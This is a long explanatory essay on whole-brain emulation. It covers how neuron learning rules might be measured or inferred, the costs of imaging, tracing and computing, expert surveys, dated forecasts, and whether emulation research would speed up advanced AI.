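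His best example comes from the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. While a mother suckles her young, neurons there fire a burst together every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin that makes her milk flow. This behaviour is easy to describe and to imitate in a program. But the physiologist Gareth Leng and others apparently took decades to get it to emerge from a model of the individual neurons, even though those neurons were unusually accessible and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. In the successful 2008 model, dendrites, which normally receive signals, had to release oxytocin and other chemicals, and those chemicals had to drift between cells instead of crossing synapses.

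Receptors are another example, and one more directly related to learning. Some just open a channel when a chemical binds to them, which is easy to model. Others, called metabotropic receptors, start a chain of reactions inside the cell. Depending on the cell, the chain may change which genes are active, which peptides the cell makes or how its synapses learn, and the effect may appear within a second or much later. No general equation covers all these chains, so a modeller would have to work out each one in each type of cell.

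Neurons may also store information in the nucleus, by changing which genes they use. In 2018 the neurobiologist David Glanzman and his colleagues took RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks and injected it into slugs that had not. The recipients' defensive reflex then lasted longer, much as it does in shocked slugs. Byrnes thinks Glanzman and others exaggerate the role of the nucleus, and that human learning mostly changes synapses. But he doubts that an emulation could leave the nucleus out entirely, and without knowing what the stored information does, people can't tell what an emulation would lose by ignoring it.

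The learning flies support part of his argument. Punishment alone made the first flies avoid the smell, and Minnick and colleagues recognised this as a fault because they knew that the circuit is supposed to link punishment to a particular smell. In a circuit whose function nobody knew, researchers might have mistaken such a large change in behaviour for successful learning.

Shiu and colleagues' simulated fly brain is evidence against his view, because it correctly predicted results that experimenters had not expected, even though nobody had tuned it to reproduce feeding or grooming. But those predictions concerned only reflexes, which involve no learning.

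The oxytocin example is also less damaging than it looks. The neurons' behaviour depended on what their own dendrites release, and a team that had measured everything these cells take in and give out could have found this without knowing anything about milk. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest against modellers who decide in advance what is worth measuring. With enough resources, modellers could instead try to measure nearly everything.

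### Measuring the rules one cell type at a time

Neurons come in types, and cells of the same type presumably follow much the same rules. When researchers sequenced RNA from 4 million neurons across the mouse brain, they found a few thousand types. If human brains are similar, experimenters would have to characterise a few thousand kinds of cell, not 86 billion individual neurons. They might not have to repeat most of this work for each person, since the 2026 memo on emulation suggests that people differ mainly in their wiring and much less in the rules that change it.

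Byrnes accepts the number of cell types but doubts that it helps. He guesses that the brain's algorithm has at most a few thousand working parts, so someone copying the brain would have about as many things to study as someone trying to understand it. Some of the cells are also very odd. At certain synapses in the thalamus, for example, three neurons meet instead of two, and one of them sends its signal from a dendrite. But having a similar number of things to study doesn't mean having a similar amount of work. A robot can repeat a measurement on the next cell type, whereas there is no standard procedure for finding out what a circuit is for.

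The memo discusses three ways to get the data. Each data point would record a neuron's type and starting state, the inputs it received and for how long, and how it changed afterward.

| Method | Estimated cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the rules from coarse recordings of whole brains | None given | Each reading averages thousands to millions of neurons, so many different rules would fit |
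| Stimulating neurons grown in a dish | About $100 million for a million measurements, $5–10 billion for a hundred million | Cells in a dish may not behave as they do in a brain |
| Simulating the molecules in a synapse | $20 billion to $2 trillion for a million measurements | Present methods need too much computing |

To measure cultured neurons, technicians would turn human stem cells into neurons on 384-well plates, wait one to three months for them to mature, stimulate them, and then fix and stain them to see what had changed. Each measurement would cost roughly $30 to $100 in materials and microscope time. Because fixing kills the cell, tracking a change at ten time points takes at least ten cells.

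The memo suggests that a million measurements might be enough if experimenters can study each cell type separately, but that they might need a hundred million or more if the rules depend heavily on context. For example, testing every combination of 3,000 cell types, ten levels of activity, ten levels of one neuromodulator and ten points in time would take 3 million measurements. Adding a second neuromodulator would raise that to 30 million, and a third to 300 million. The brain has more than 200 neuromodulators, so experimenters could never test every combination. They would have to guess which ones matter, and they would guess better if they knew something about what the cells do.

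Neurons in a dish also lack the cells they would normally connect with, and those grown from stem cells can stay immature for a long time. Even a precisely measured learning rule might therefore differ from the one in a 40-year-old's cortex.

Simulating a synapse's molecules avoids the need to grow neurons in a dish. All the numbers in such a model are physical quantities, such as how tightly two proteins bind, so in principle nobody needs to know what the synapse is for. The memo's benchmark simulation covered ten seconds of one set of reactions in a single dendritic spine and took about 2,400 processor-core hours. Learning takes minutes or hours and involves many more reactions, so the memo estimates that one useful measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, even on graphics processors. The simulation would show every molecule at every moment, which might reduce the number of measurements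 needed by a factor of 10 to 100. Better algorithms could also make simulation far cheaper, while neurons will still take months to mature. But the simulation would include only reactions that biologists already know about, and its output would not reveal any they had missed.

### Working backwards from activity and behaviour

Researchers can also try to infer a learning rule from what it does to a network. Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues, in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* (2024), assume that a synapse changes according to some unknown function:

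Δw = g(x, y, w, r)

Here x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, w is the current strength of the synapse, and r is a reward signal. The function g can be written as a sum of terms such as x·r or x·y, each with an unknown coefficient. A computer starts with trial coefficients, runs a model network, compares the network's activity or choices with the data, and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the mismatch.

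The team first tried this on simulated data, where they knew the learning rule. In one test it was Oja's rule, Δw = x·y − y²·w, a version of Hebb's rule that keeps synapses from growing without limit. The method recovered the rule from the neurons' activity alone. It still did well with data from only half of the receiving neurons, but did poorly when the recordings were both sparse and noisy.

The team then applied the method to 18 living flies. Each fly chose repeatedly between two smells in a Y-shaped arena, where one smell was more likely to bring a reward and the odds changed over time. The inferred rule strengthened synapses when activity and reward coincided. Adding a term for a synapse's current strength made the rule fit the flies' choices better, and the term's coefficient was negative, so synapses faded in proportion to their strength. Without measuring any synapses, the team had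 found evidence that the flies forget actively, somewhat more slowly than they learn.

However, an emulation fitted to match behaviour could make the right choices with the wrong synaptic strengths. Mehta and colleagues compared five reward-based rules in simulations, using a small neural network to represent g. For the simplest rule, the fitted model accounted for 65% of the deviance, a measure of how well it predicted choices, and tracked the synaptic strengths with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). For the most complicated rule, it accounted for 80% of the deviance, the best result of the five, but the R² for synaptic strengths was only 0.27, the worst.

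Recordings of neural activity can be just as ambiguous. Another group generated activity with Oja's rule, then trained one artificial network to invent learning rules and a second to tell the resulting activity from the original. They found several rules that produced statistically indistinguishable activity but changed the synapses in quite different ways. The circuit usually had just three input neurons and one output. The group required a match only in overall statistics, not on each run. A stricter test might have excluded some of the rules, but real circuits have many more synapses than experimenters have recordings.

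*Memory by a thousand rules* describes a search for sets of four learning rules, one for each kind of connection among excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The search selected sets only for keeping a spiking network stable, and it found thousands. The stable networks almost automatically had simple memory, such as telling a new stimulus from a familiar one. This is encouraging for building a machine that learns by any means, since many rule sets will do, but less so for measuring the brain's rules one cell type at a time. Most of the rules were unstable on their own and worked only in combination, so four measurements that each look nearly right might not work together.

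*Discovering heterogeneous synaptic plasticity rules via large-scale neural evolution* uses artificial evolution to search for learning rules in a realistic model of the mouse's visual cortex, with different rules for different types of synapse. Someone has to choose what such a search selects for, whether stability or success at a task, much as Lappalainen and colleagues had to know that their circuit detects motion. These searches find rules that could produce the chosen result, and experiments on living synapses would have to show which of them the brain uses.

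### Testing a copy that nobody fully understands

Builders might not need to know why a detail of the brain matters if they could test whether it does. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a large set of tests that compare an emulation with the original brain. Some measure network activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely their firing is synchronized. Others are standard psychological tests. In one, people sort cards by a rule they have to infer from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. Testers could also ask about memories that only the scanned person has. The emulation should match the original rather than score well, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic.

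With such tests, designers could run versions with more or less detail and keep the one that needs the least computation and still matches well enough. For example, a simulation that updates its neurons at overly long intervals can make them fire in sync when real neurons would not. This fault fades as the intervals get shorter, so an engineer can correct it without knowing what synchronized firing does.

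This answers part of Byrnes's argument, because the tests would show that a model had failed, but they would not always show which detail was missing. If 30 details are in doubt and each matters independently, 30 extra runs could show which are needed. If they matter only in combination, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) versions to consider. Linssen and Koene themselves warn that individually subtle effects can have large interactions.

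Learning is especially hard to test. A wrong learning rule might do no visible damage for weeks, so testing each version in an emulation that runs at human speed could take weeks. Linssen and Koene suggest running the first tests immediately after the upload, before the person's strange new circumstances change them. This is sensible for old memories and skills, but a faulty learning rule would not have had time to do harm. Later comparisons would have to rely on other people or on records of how fast the person used to learn, because the scan would have destroyed the original brain. Linssen and Koene conclude that a comprehensive set of tests is necessary but not sufficient.

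### Training a substitute

Some people who want emulations would skip most of the neuroscience. Participants in one workshop proposed filling a mouse's surroundings with cameras and sensors, building a matching virtual mouse, and training an artificial neural network to control its body until it behaved like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from a scan of the mouse's brain, so it could eventually turn a scan into a working copy. Supporters reason that behaviour carries information about the mechanism that produces it, and that a network trained on enough behaviour will recover much of that mechanism.

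Fitting a virtual mouse to a real one's behaviour would recover only what that behaviour reveals. Like the language model trained on a diary, the virtual mouse could fit all the data and still work differently inside. Recordings of neurons would narrow the possibilities. Zanichelli and colleagues think that models with few built-in assumptions about biology could in theory do well for small animals, because experimenters can collect plenty of data from them. But they expect that recordings of a human brain at the level of single cells will probably never be available. Their report does not address whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality.

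A compromise would keep the scanned wiring and use machine learning only to find a substitute, G′, for the brain's missing learning rule, G. Builders would adjust G′ until the emulation learned well. One objection, from a recent forum essay, is that this would select G′ for being useful rather than for being human. The copy might behave like the person for half a minute and then slowly turn into someone else.

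How fast the emulation drifted would depend on whether its errors pointed in the same direction. Suppose G′ adds one unit of error each day. After 400 days, errors in random directions would add up to about 20 units, because random errors grow with the square root of time, while errors in the same direction would add up to 400. A wrong rule tends to make the same mistake every day, so 400 is probably the better estimate unless the emulation can correct itself.

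Training G′ on how real brains change would reduce the drift, but would require long recordings that nobody has. The guess in the 2026 memo is that people could imitate a few seconds of an emulation's behaviour with fairly few resources, but the memo expresses much less confidence about imitating how memories and beliefs develop over months.

This objection is serious for someone who hopes to survive as an upload. It matters less for human-level machine intelligence, since a copy that learned accountancy differently from the original person could still work as an accountant. But engineers who could build a G′ that learned as well as a human brain would already have much of what they need for an artificial intelligence. The scan would add an adult's existing knowledge and character, which most employers would not need.

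### What the genome can hold

Byrnes expects any successful emulation to come from reverse-engineering, which means working out what the brain's parts do and how. Engineers would write an efficient version of the brain's algorithm, then use a scan to fill in one person's memories, beliefs and desires. He compares a neuron to a transistor. A full model of a transistor has dozens of parameters, but someone who only wants to reproduce a chip's calculations can treat each transistor as a switch. The switch model gets the effects of temperature completely wrong, but that doesn't matter for this purpose. Nobody could learn that a switch is enough by studying the transistor without knowing what the chip is for.

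In his view, people can draw on studies of brain injury and stimulation, on what an animal needs to do to survive, and on what computer scientists know about algorithms, so they don't have to discover everything by measuring neurons.

Byrnes thinks the task is manageable mainly because the genome is small. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can hold two bits, so the genome can hold at most about 775 megabytes, and it has to describe the rest of the body as well as the brain. The memo's estimate for an adult's synapses is 2 petabytes, more than two million times as much, so the genome can't specify each synapse individually. Byrnes concludes that it specifies learning algorithms, which then run for about a billion seconds (some 32 years) and build up the adult's complexity. Understanding how that complexity develops might require understanding only a few thousand things,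 compared with perhaps billions to understand everything in an adult's head.

A critic with a background in virology objected that 20,000 genes can combine in an astronomical number of ways, and that a single protein often does many jobs. Byrnes answered that 30 independent genetic switches could produce a billion kinds of cell, but researchers would only have to understand the 30 switches. The critic supplied a good example of this. Many neurons make random combinations of certain surface proteins, which seem to help each cell recognise its own branches and avoid connecting to itself. Someone who knows this can leave the proteins out of a model and forbid neurons from connecting to themselves.

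The genome argument makes it very likely that the brain's learning rules have a short description compared with an adult's memories, but it doesn't show that they are easy to find. A short program can do things that its reader would never guess. The genome also relies on surroundings and chemistry that it doesn't describe, such as the laws by which proteins fold.

The argument also doesn't favour understanding over copying as much as Byrnes suggests. The same limit applies to the number of cell types, receptors and reactions that a copier has to measure. If the limit allowed only a few thousand parts to evolve, a patient team could in principle characterise them all. The team would have trouble with combinations of parts and with knowing when to stop, and a rough idea of what each part does would save a great deal of work. In practice, builders would probably combine the two routes, using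 functional knowledge where they had it and measuring without it elsewhere.

### Whether the rules would produce artificial intelligence first

If people did find the learning rules, they could use them without copying anyone's brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a high-level understanding of the brain would probably let people build artificial intelligence, which would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation. Artificial intelligence might also speed up neuroscience, which would help people who wanted emulations for other reasons.

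The forum essay uses this to argue against emulation research. Some parts of a brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will be able to emulate those parts well before they can emulate the whole. By the time they are close to emulating a whole brain, the parts they can copy will include whatever makes human learning powerful. AI companies are better equipped than neuroscientists to use these parts, and the knowledge will spread. The essay's author expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity, and so concludes that emulation research does harm until it fully succeeds, and that full success is unlikely.

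The author considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. A secret project might keep its discoveries to itself, but it would have to be very large and stay secret for years. Researchers might copy a brain without learning anything general, but they would still develop the tools for copying a piece of cortex, and others could enlarge and train that piece. Researchers might also leave the learning rules out of the emulation, but the author thinks this would produce something like a person who lasts for a minute, which is about as useful as existing language models.

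The history of deep learning offers little support for the fear. According to the 2026 memo, neuroscience contributed directly to only two of the field's main advances, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks of 1989. The memo lists a weak connection for a few others and none for most, including the transformer design behind today's language models. From such figures it estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day for each year that remains before it arrives, or four days at the high end.

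The forum essay attributes the small influence of neuroscience on AI to how little neuroscientists have worked out so far. This is a fair answer, because an average over past discoveries is weak evidence about a discovery of a new kind. The memo allows for such a discovery by assuming a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight worth five years of progress, an expected gain of one year per decade. It describes this assumption as generous and credits emulation with only a small part of the gain, in proportion to its share of the spending. But a project that set out to find the cortex's learning rules would account for a larger share of the chance of such an insight than of the spending.

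How much good or harm the rules could do depends on what they would add to existing methods. Language models already do hours of skilled work, and nobody copied their training from a brain. Human-level artificial intelligence is therefore likely to come before a complete human emulation, whether or not anyone finds the brain's rules. The strongest reason to think the rules would still be valuable is that people learn from much less data than language models do. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while developers train large language models on trillions. Nobody knows how much of that difference comes from the learning rules rather than the brain's inborn layout, its senses or its ability to act on the world.

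The form of the rules also matters. A compact principle, of the sort Byrnes expects, would be easy to use in other machines, while a catalogue of measurements on thousands of cell types would be much less useful without the rest of the brain. Researchers' findings so far pose no obvious danger. The rule that Asis gave the fly fits on one line, and on its own it gives an engineer no better way to train a language model. The essay's argument is therefore much stronger against a future project close to emulating human cortex than against present work on worms and flies.

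### The case for mapping the wiring anyway

Byrnes shares the fear of machines that learn the way the cortex does, and he would prefer that people could copy a brain without understanding it. They could use such an emulation to run a trusted person, but for little else. If they understood it, they could also give it ten times as much cortex, or replace its human drives with a desire to raise a company's share price.

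He nevertheless argues for mapping the human connectome. Both routes to emulation need the map, and he expects the mapping to be the slow and expensive part. He also thinks people should study the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he regards as the source of innate drives, long before they work out the cortex. Knowing how the brain produces kindness or curiosity might help designers give an AI better motives. He regrets that neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms mostly work on the cortex and the regions closely tied to it. The forum essay partly accepts that connectomics could be an exception to the case against emulation research.

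A map of the whole brain would include the cortex, though, and its makers could not control who used it. According to the essay, a company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists has talked about collecting data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". A wiring map would be useful to such a company, but the company would still have to find the learning rules some other way. Biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring for forty years and cannot read the worm's learning rules from it.

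## Costs, expert opinion and forecasts

Byrnes expects the mapping to be the slow and expensive part of emulation. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, published an estimate that mapping a mouse's brain could take 17 years. The images would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing of neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, writes in his Asimov Press essay that he found the idea of emulation absurd at the time. He now thinks a project could map a mouse's brain in about five years for $100 million. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's.

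### Imaging the tissue

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging a human brain with present electron microscopes would cost about $100 billion. This figure builds on a calculation by Zanichelli and colleagues, who estimated that twenty of the fastest machines, running day and night, would need about four years to image a mouse's brain. That is 80 microscope-years, which scales up to about 190,000 for a human brain, or 48,000 machines if each lasts four years. Each machine costs $0.5–10 million, plus roughly the same again for maintenance. The total could range from about $50 billion to $1 trillion, so $100 billion is near the low end.

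The other price is about $4 billion, for expansion microscopy. The best current method, LICONN, takes 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre on an ordinary microscope. At that rate, a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years, which is slower than electron microscopy. A newer type of microscope, ExA-SPIM, records image points 56 times as fast, but not yet sharply enough to trace every neuron. The memo's estimate depends on combining LICONN's tissue preparation with ExA-SPIM's speed in a system that nobody has yet built. The job would then take 16,000 microscope-years, and 16,000 microscopes at up to $250,000 each would cost about $4 billion.

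The $4 billion also covers only one round of staining, which can label four to six kinds of protein. A learning emulation would probably need more labels than a frozen one, because a synapse's chemistry helps determine whether and how it changes. Twenty labels would take four or five rounds, and the cost would rise in proportion, to $16–20 billion. Schons says modellers might need hundreds of labels. One neuroscientist quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute already wants the chemical signature of every connection and recordings of the whole animal's neural activity during behaviour.

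### Tracing the neurons

Tracing neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and checking one still costs about $1,000. Mapping a whole human brain for $1 billion would require a full cost of about one cent per neuron.

Schons changed position on tracing mostly because of two recent inventions. Google's PATHFINDER software learned from thousands of checked neurons to reject joins between fragments that would produce an implausible shape, which cuts human checking about 80-fold. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a distinct colour and makes the cell easier to follow.

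Even an 80-fold cut in correction work would be far too small for a human brain. Experts correcting the tracing in a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, and an eightieth of that would still occupy nearly two million people for a year. A human map therefore depends on tracing software whose output needs almost no checking. Schons reports that many experts expect such software soon. If they are right, he estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, and each later one tens of billions, because the microscopes would already have been bought.

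### From operations to chips

The computing estimate in the memo starts from a model that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed. In this model, each neuron has five compartments, and synapses change in the short term but not the long term. The program updates each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times per simulated second, at about eight operations per update. This comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The neurons account for only 2% of it.

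An H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies use in large numbers, can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind a second, so the arithmetic alone would require about 200,000 of them. Moving the data would take longer than the arithmetic, because each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the chips have to read every synapse 10,000 times a second. Allowing for this raises the number to between 400,000 and a million chips.

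But nearly all of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so in more than 99.9% of updates no spike has arrived. Between spikes, a synapse's short-term variables fade along a known curve, so the program can wait for the next spike and then calculate the synapse's current state directly, in about 100 operations. The neurons still need regular updates, and chips handle scattered data badly, so the memo's estimate is that the whole simulation would run 10 to 50 times as fast, rather than hundreds. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the speed again.

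| Stage of the estimate | Operations per second | Memory | H100s for one real-time emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular updates, no long-term learning | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 petabytes | 400,000 to 1 million |
| Learning added | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 petabytes | About 1 million |
| Updates only at spikes, shorter numbers | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 petabytes | About 40,000 |
| Weakest synapses removed | 3–6 × 10¹⁷ | 1–2 petabytes | 10,000 to 20,000 |

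After these savings, memory becomes the limit. About 9,000 H100s could do 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. (The memo's appendix, which its author produced with the AI model Claude, gives 5,000, but that figure seems to include the gain from shorter numbers twice.) But a spike could reach any synapse at any moment, so all 170 trillion have to stay in the chips' fast memory, even when idle. At 80 gigabytes per H100, 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 of them.

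The often-quoted range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips therefore depends on an untested step. To get below 40,000, the builders would have to delete the weakest 50–90% of synapses or find some other way to save memory. A frozen copy might still work after the deletion, but deleting synapses would be riskier in an emulation that has to learn. New synapses mostly start small and weak, and some of those deleted might have become a lasting record of later learning.

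### What learning adds

Adding learning to an emulation roughly doubles the memory needed for each synapse, from 16 to 32 bytes. The extra bytes record recent spikes, calcium and whether a change has become permanent. By the memo's central estimate, learning also doubles the arithmetic, or increases it nearly fivefold if calcium needs updating every millisecond. The extra arithmetic would matter less than the extra bytes because memory determines how many chips are needed.

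Learning also makes it harder to use shorter numbers. A 16-bit number holds about three decimal digits, so if a synapse has a strength of 0.5 and the learning rule adds 0.0002, the computer rounds the result back to 0.5. A rule that works through thousands of tiny steps would have no effect. If the variables involved in learning stay at 32 bits, total memory rises to about 4.5 petabytes, which would fill about 56,000 chips. The simulator would need even more memory if it allowed for rewiring by keeping empty slots for new synapses.

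Learning also increases the memory needed to run many copies of an emulation. If the wiring is fixed, the list of connections and their long-term strengths is read-only, so a thousand copies of the same person could share it, and each would need its own memory only for activity and short-term changes. AI companies serve many users from one set of model weights in much the same way. Copies that learn soon differ from one another, so each needs its own complete set of strengths and its own backups. Hanson's economy of workers copied by the million would be much cheaper to run if the workers could not learn, but then nobody could train them.

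### What an hour of emulated work would cost

At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. They could run an emulation at up to about five times human speed. Each step of the model covers a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, so at five times human speed the chips have 20 microseconds to complete it. Calculating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the chips to exchange spikes. At ten times human speed, the chips would have only 10 microseconds per step, which is too short for the calculation alone.

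An hour of the emulated person's work would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with the memo's estimate of about $200 for a senior professional. The higher figure would have to fall 200-fold to match that. Even if memory became ten times cheaper every 4.8 years, the trend that Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008, the fall would take 11 years. The same 20,000 chips could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

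No one has shown that an emulation could run this fast. The closest attempt was in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, mainly because the processors had to wait for data from one another. The researchers also gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses and guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. An emulation running at five times human speed would have to be 600 times as fast as this simulation, with a more complicated model.

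A program that needs far less computation may exist. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, hundreds of times fewer than the most efficient version in the table. But to find such a program, people would have to either understand the brain's algorithm, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary, or train a substitute that might not stay faithful to the brain for long.

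### How the 2008 estimates have aged

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when a computer able to emulate a human brain in real time would cost $1 million. They used two trends, a fast one based on supercomputers and a slow one based on ordinary computers.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Memory | Year by the fast trend | Year by the slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes | 2019 | 2042 |
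| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10 petabytes | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes | 2044 | 2087 |

A budget of $1 billion makes these dates 11 years earlier on the fast trend and 19 years earlier on the slow one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiological detail is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

The fast trend has already failed. At the speed the memo gives for an H100, 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 15,000 chips, and renting them for a day and a half would cost more than $1 million. The slow trend could still turn out to be right.

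The roadmap's memory figures are within a factor of four of the memo's. Its processing figures at the level of electrophysiology are much higher, because Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for 10¹⁵ compartments, while the newer model has five per neuron, or about 4 × 10¹¹ in all. Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing to be a more serious obstacle than memory. The newer estimate makes memory the more serious obstacle, but only because its author assumes that far fewer compartments are enough and that synapses need updating only when spikes occur. If neurons need as many compartments as the roadmap allowed for, processing would again be the harder problem.

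### What neuroscientists and AI researchers think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on how the brain stores memories, and 279 came from the listings of a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were only 12% for the first group and 7% for the second, although the researchers paid participants. The invitation mentioned memory but not emulation, so enthusiasts for emulation are less likely to have been over-represented.

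About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular details. Fewer (46%) agreed that a snapshot of a brain's entire structure, including its molecules, would in theory be enough to recover at least one specific memory, and 32% disagreed.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memory, given its perfectly preserved brain and recordings from other members of its species. The median answer was 40%, rising to 62% with detailed recordings from the same animal before its death. The 40% figure is more relevant to people, since nobody can record a whole human brain cell by cell. Opinions varied widely on whether the preserved animal brain would keep enough information to decode any long-term memories at all, with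 answers clustered around 10% and 75% and a median of 41%.

Respondents then chose the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist.

| Animal | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are medians, and respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the date for human emulation is less precise than it looks. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as a copy whose responses would be indistinguishable from the original's. To meet that definition for longer than a short test, a copy would have to learn.

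In a survey of AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose several. Of the 170 who replied, 29% chose whole-brain emulation, compared with 48% for cognitive science and 40% for artificial neural networks. Emulation was the choice of 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence, but of none of the most-cited AI researchers who replied. The survey is a poor guide to which route works, because fewer than half of the respondents chose artificial neural networks, which have since produced today's leading AI systems.

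### Dated forecasts

Forecasts of brain simulation have been wrong before. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years (*Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Scientific American). Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected, according to Schons (2025) in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade, had related goals.

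*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) uses the most explicit forecasting method. It simulates 100,000 possible futures, randomly drawing for each one the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for computer prices, and dates for success in scanning and in neuroscience. Emulation arrives once the budget covers the necessary computing and both scanning and neuroscience have succeeded. Among the futures in which emulation arrives, half reach it by 2064 and only 2.4% before 2040.

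In 20% of Sandberg's futures, computers never became good enough, so the model's chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40%. With an older set of data on computer prices, 51% of the futures failed. Sandberg also assumed that neuroscientists will eventually learn how to turn a scan into a working model, and he describes the inputs as largely his own guesses. Computing was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. That ranking looks out of date. According to the memo, the world should have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough in principle to run about 2,000 emulations, but nobody has the data or the learning rules to build one.

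Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, used scenarios instead of probabilities. They considered four required technologies and were mainly uncertain about whether engineers could build tiny probes to collect data inside living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. In the most likely of their four scenarios, emulation exists by 2063. No such brain probes are in use, and the newer cost estimates rely on scanning dead tissue.

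In the Asimov Press essay, Schons gives dates he calls optimistic. If researchers first succeed in emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. His budget depends on mapping getting cheaper, since he estimates the first human map alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment.

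| Forecast | When a human emulation might exist | Fixed wiring or learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Before mid-century, if electrophysiology is enough | The goal includes learning, but the computing figures have no separate item for it |
| Sandberg | Even odds by 2064, if it ever happens | Not separated; learning rules would fall under neuroscience |
| Eth and colleagues | By 2063, in the likeliest scenario | Aims for a mind with its memories and skills intact |
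| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Even odds by 2125 | Learning, by implication |
| Schons for Asimov Press | Late 2040s at best, possibly the 2090s | Disputed |
| The 2026 memo, without advanced AI | Mid-2040s at the earliest | Fixed wiring, for a few seconds of behaviour |
| The 2026 memo, with advanced AI | About a year or more after that AI | Learning |

Schons's entry is disputed. He lists changes in wiring among the necessary parts of an emulation, which suggests that his forecast is for one that can learn. The memo's author reads it as a forecast for a frozen emulation. That reading also has some support, because the computing figures in the report Schons led leave out long-term changes, and he gives no separate cost or date for finding the learning rules. Experiments to measure those rules could cost billions of dollars more. The late 2040s are therefore best taken as an optimistic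 date for an emulated brain that runs but can't necessarily learn a job.

The recent forecasts are also less independent than they look. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) puts human emulation "a few decades away" and expects fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years. The article is about the report that Schons led, which one of the institute's own researchers helped write. The memo starts from the same report and quotes Schons's dates. Neuroscientists outside this group are much more cautious. The median survey respondent did not expect even a worm emulation until 2045, though the survey's strict definition may explain part of the difference.

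All these dates depend on funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. Spending on emulation itself is probably in the low tens of millions. A human emulation by the late 2040s would need an average of at least $1 billion a year, starting soon.

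### Which would arrive first

Trained AI already does part of what emulation was meant to do. METR's measurements and OpenAI's figures show AI agents completing tasks that take skilled people hours, and the agents are improving within months. Every forecast in the table puts human emulation decades away unless advanced AI helps to build it. For emulation to come first, AI would have to stall for about twenty years while spending on emulation rose perhaps a hundredfold. Even then, partial emulations might speed up other AI, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues.

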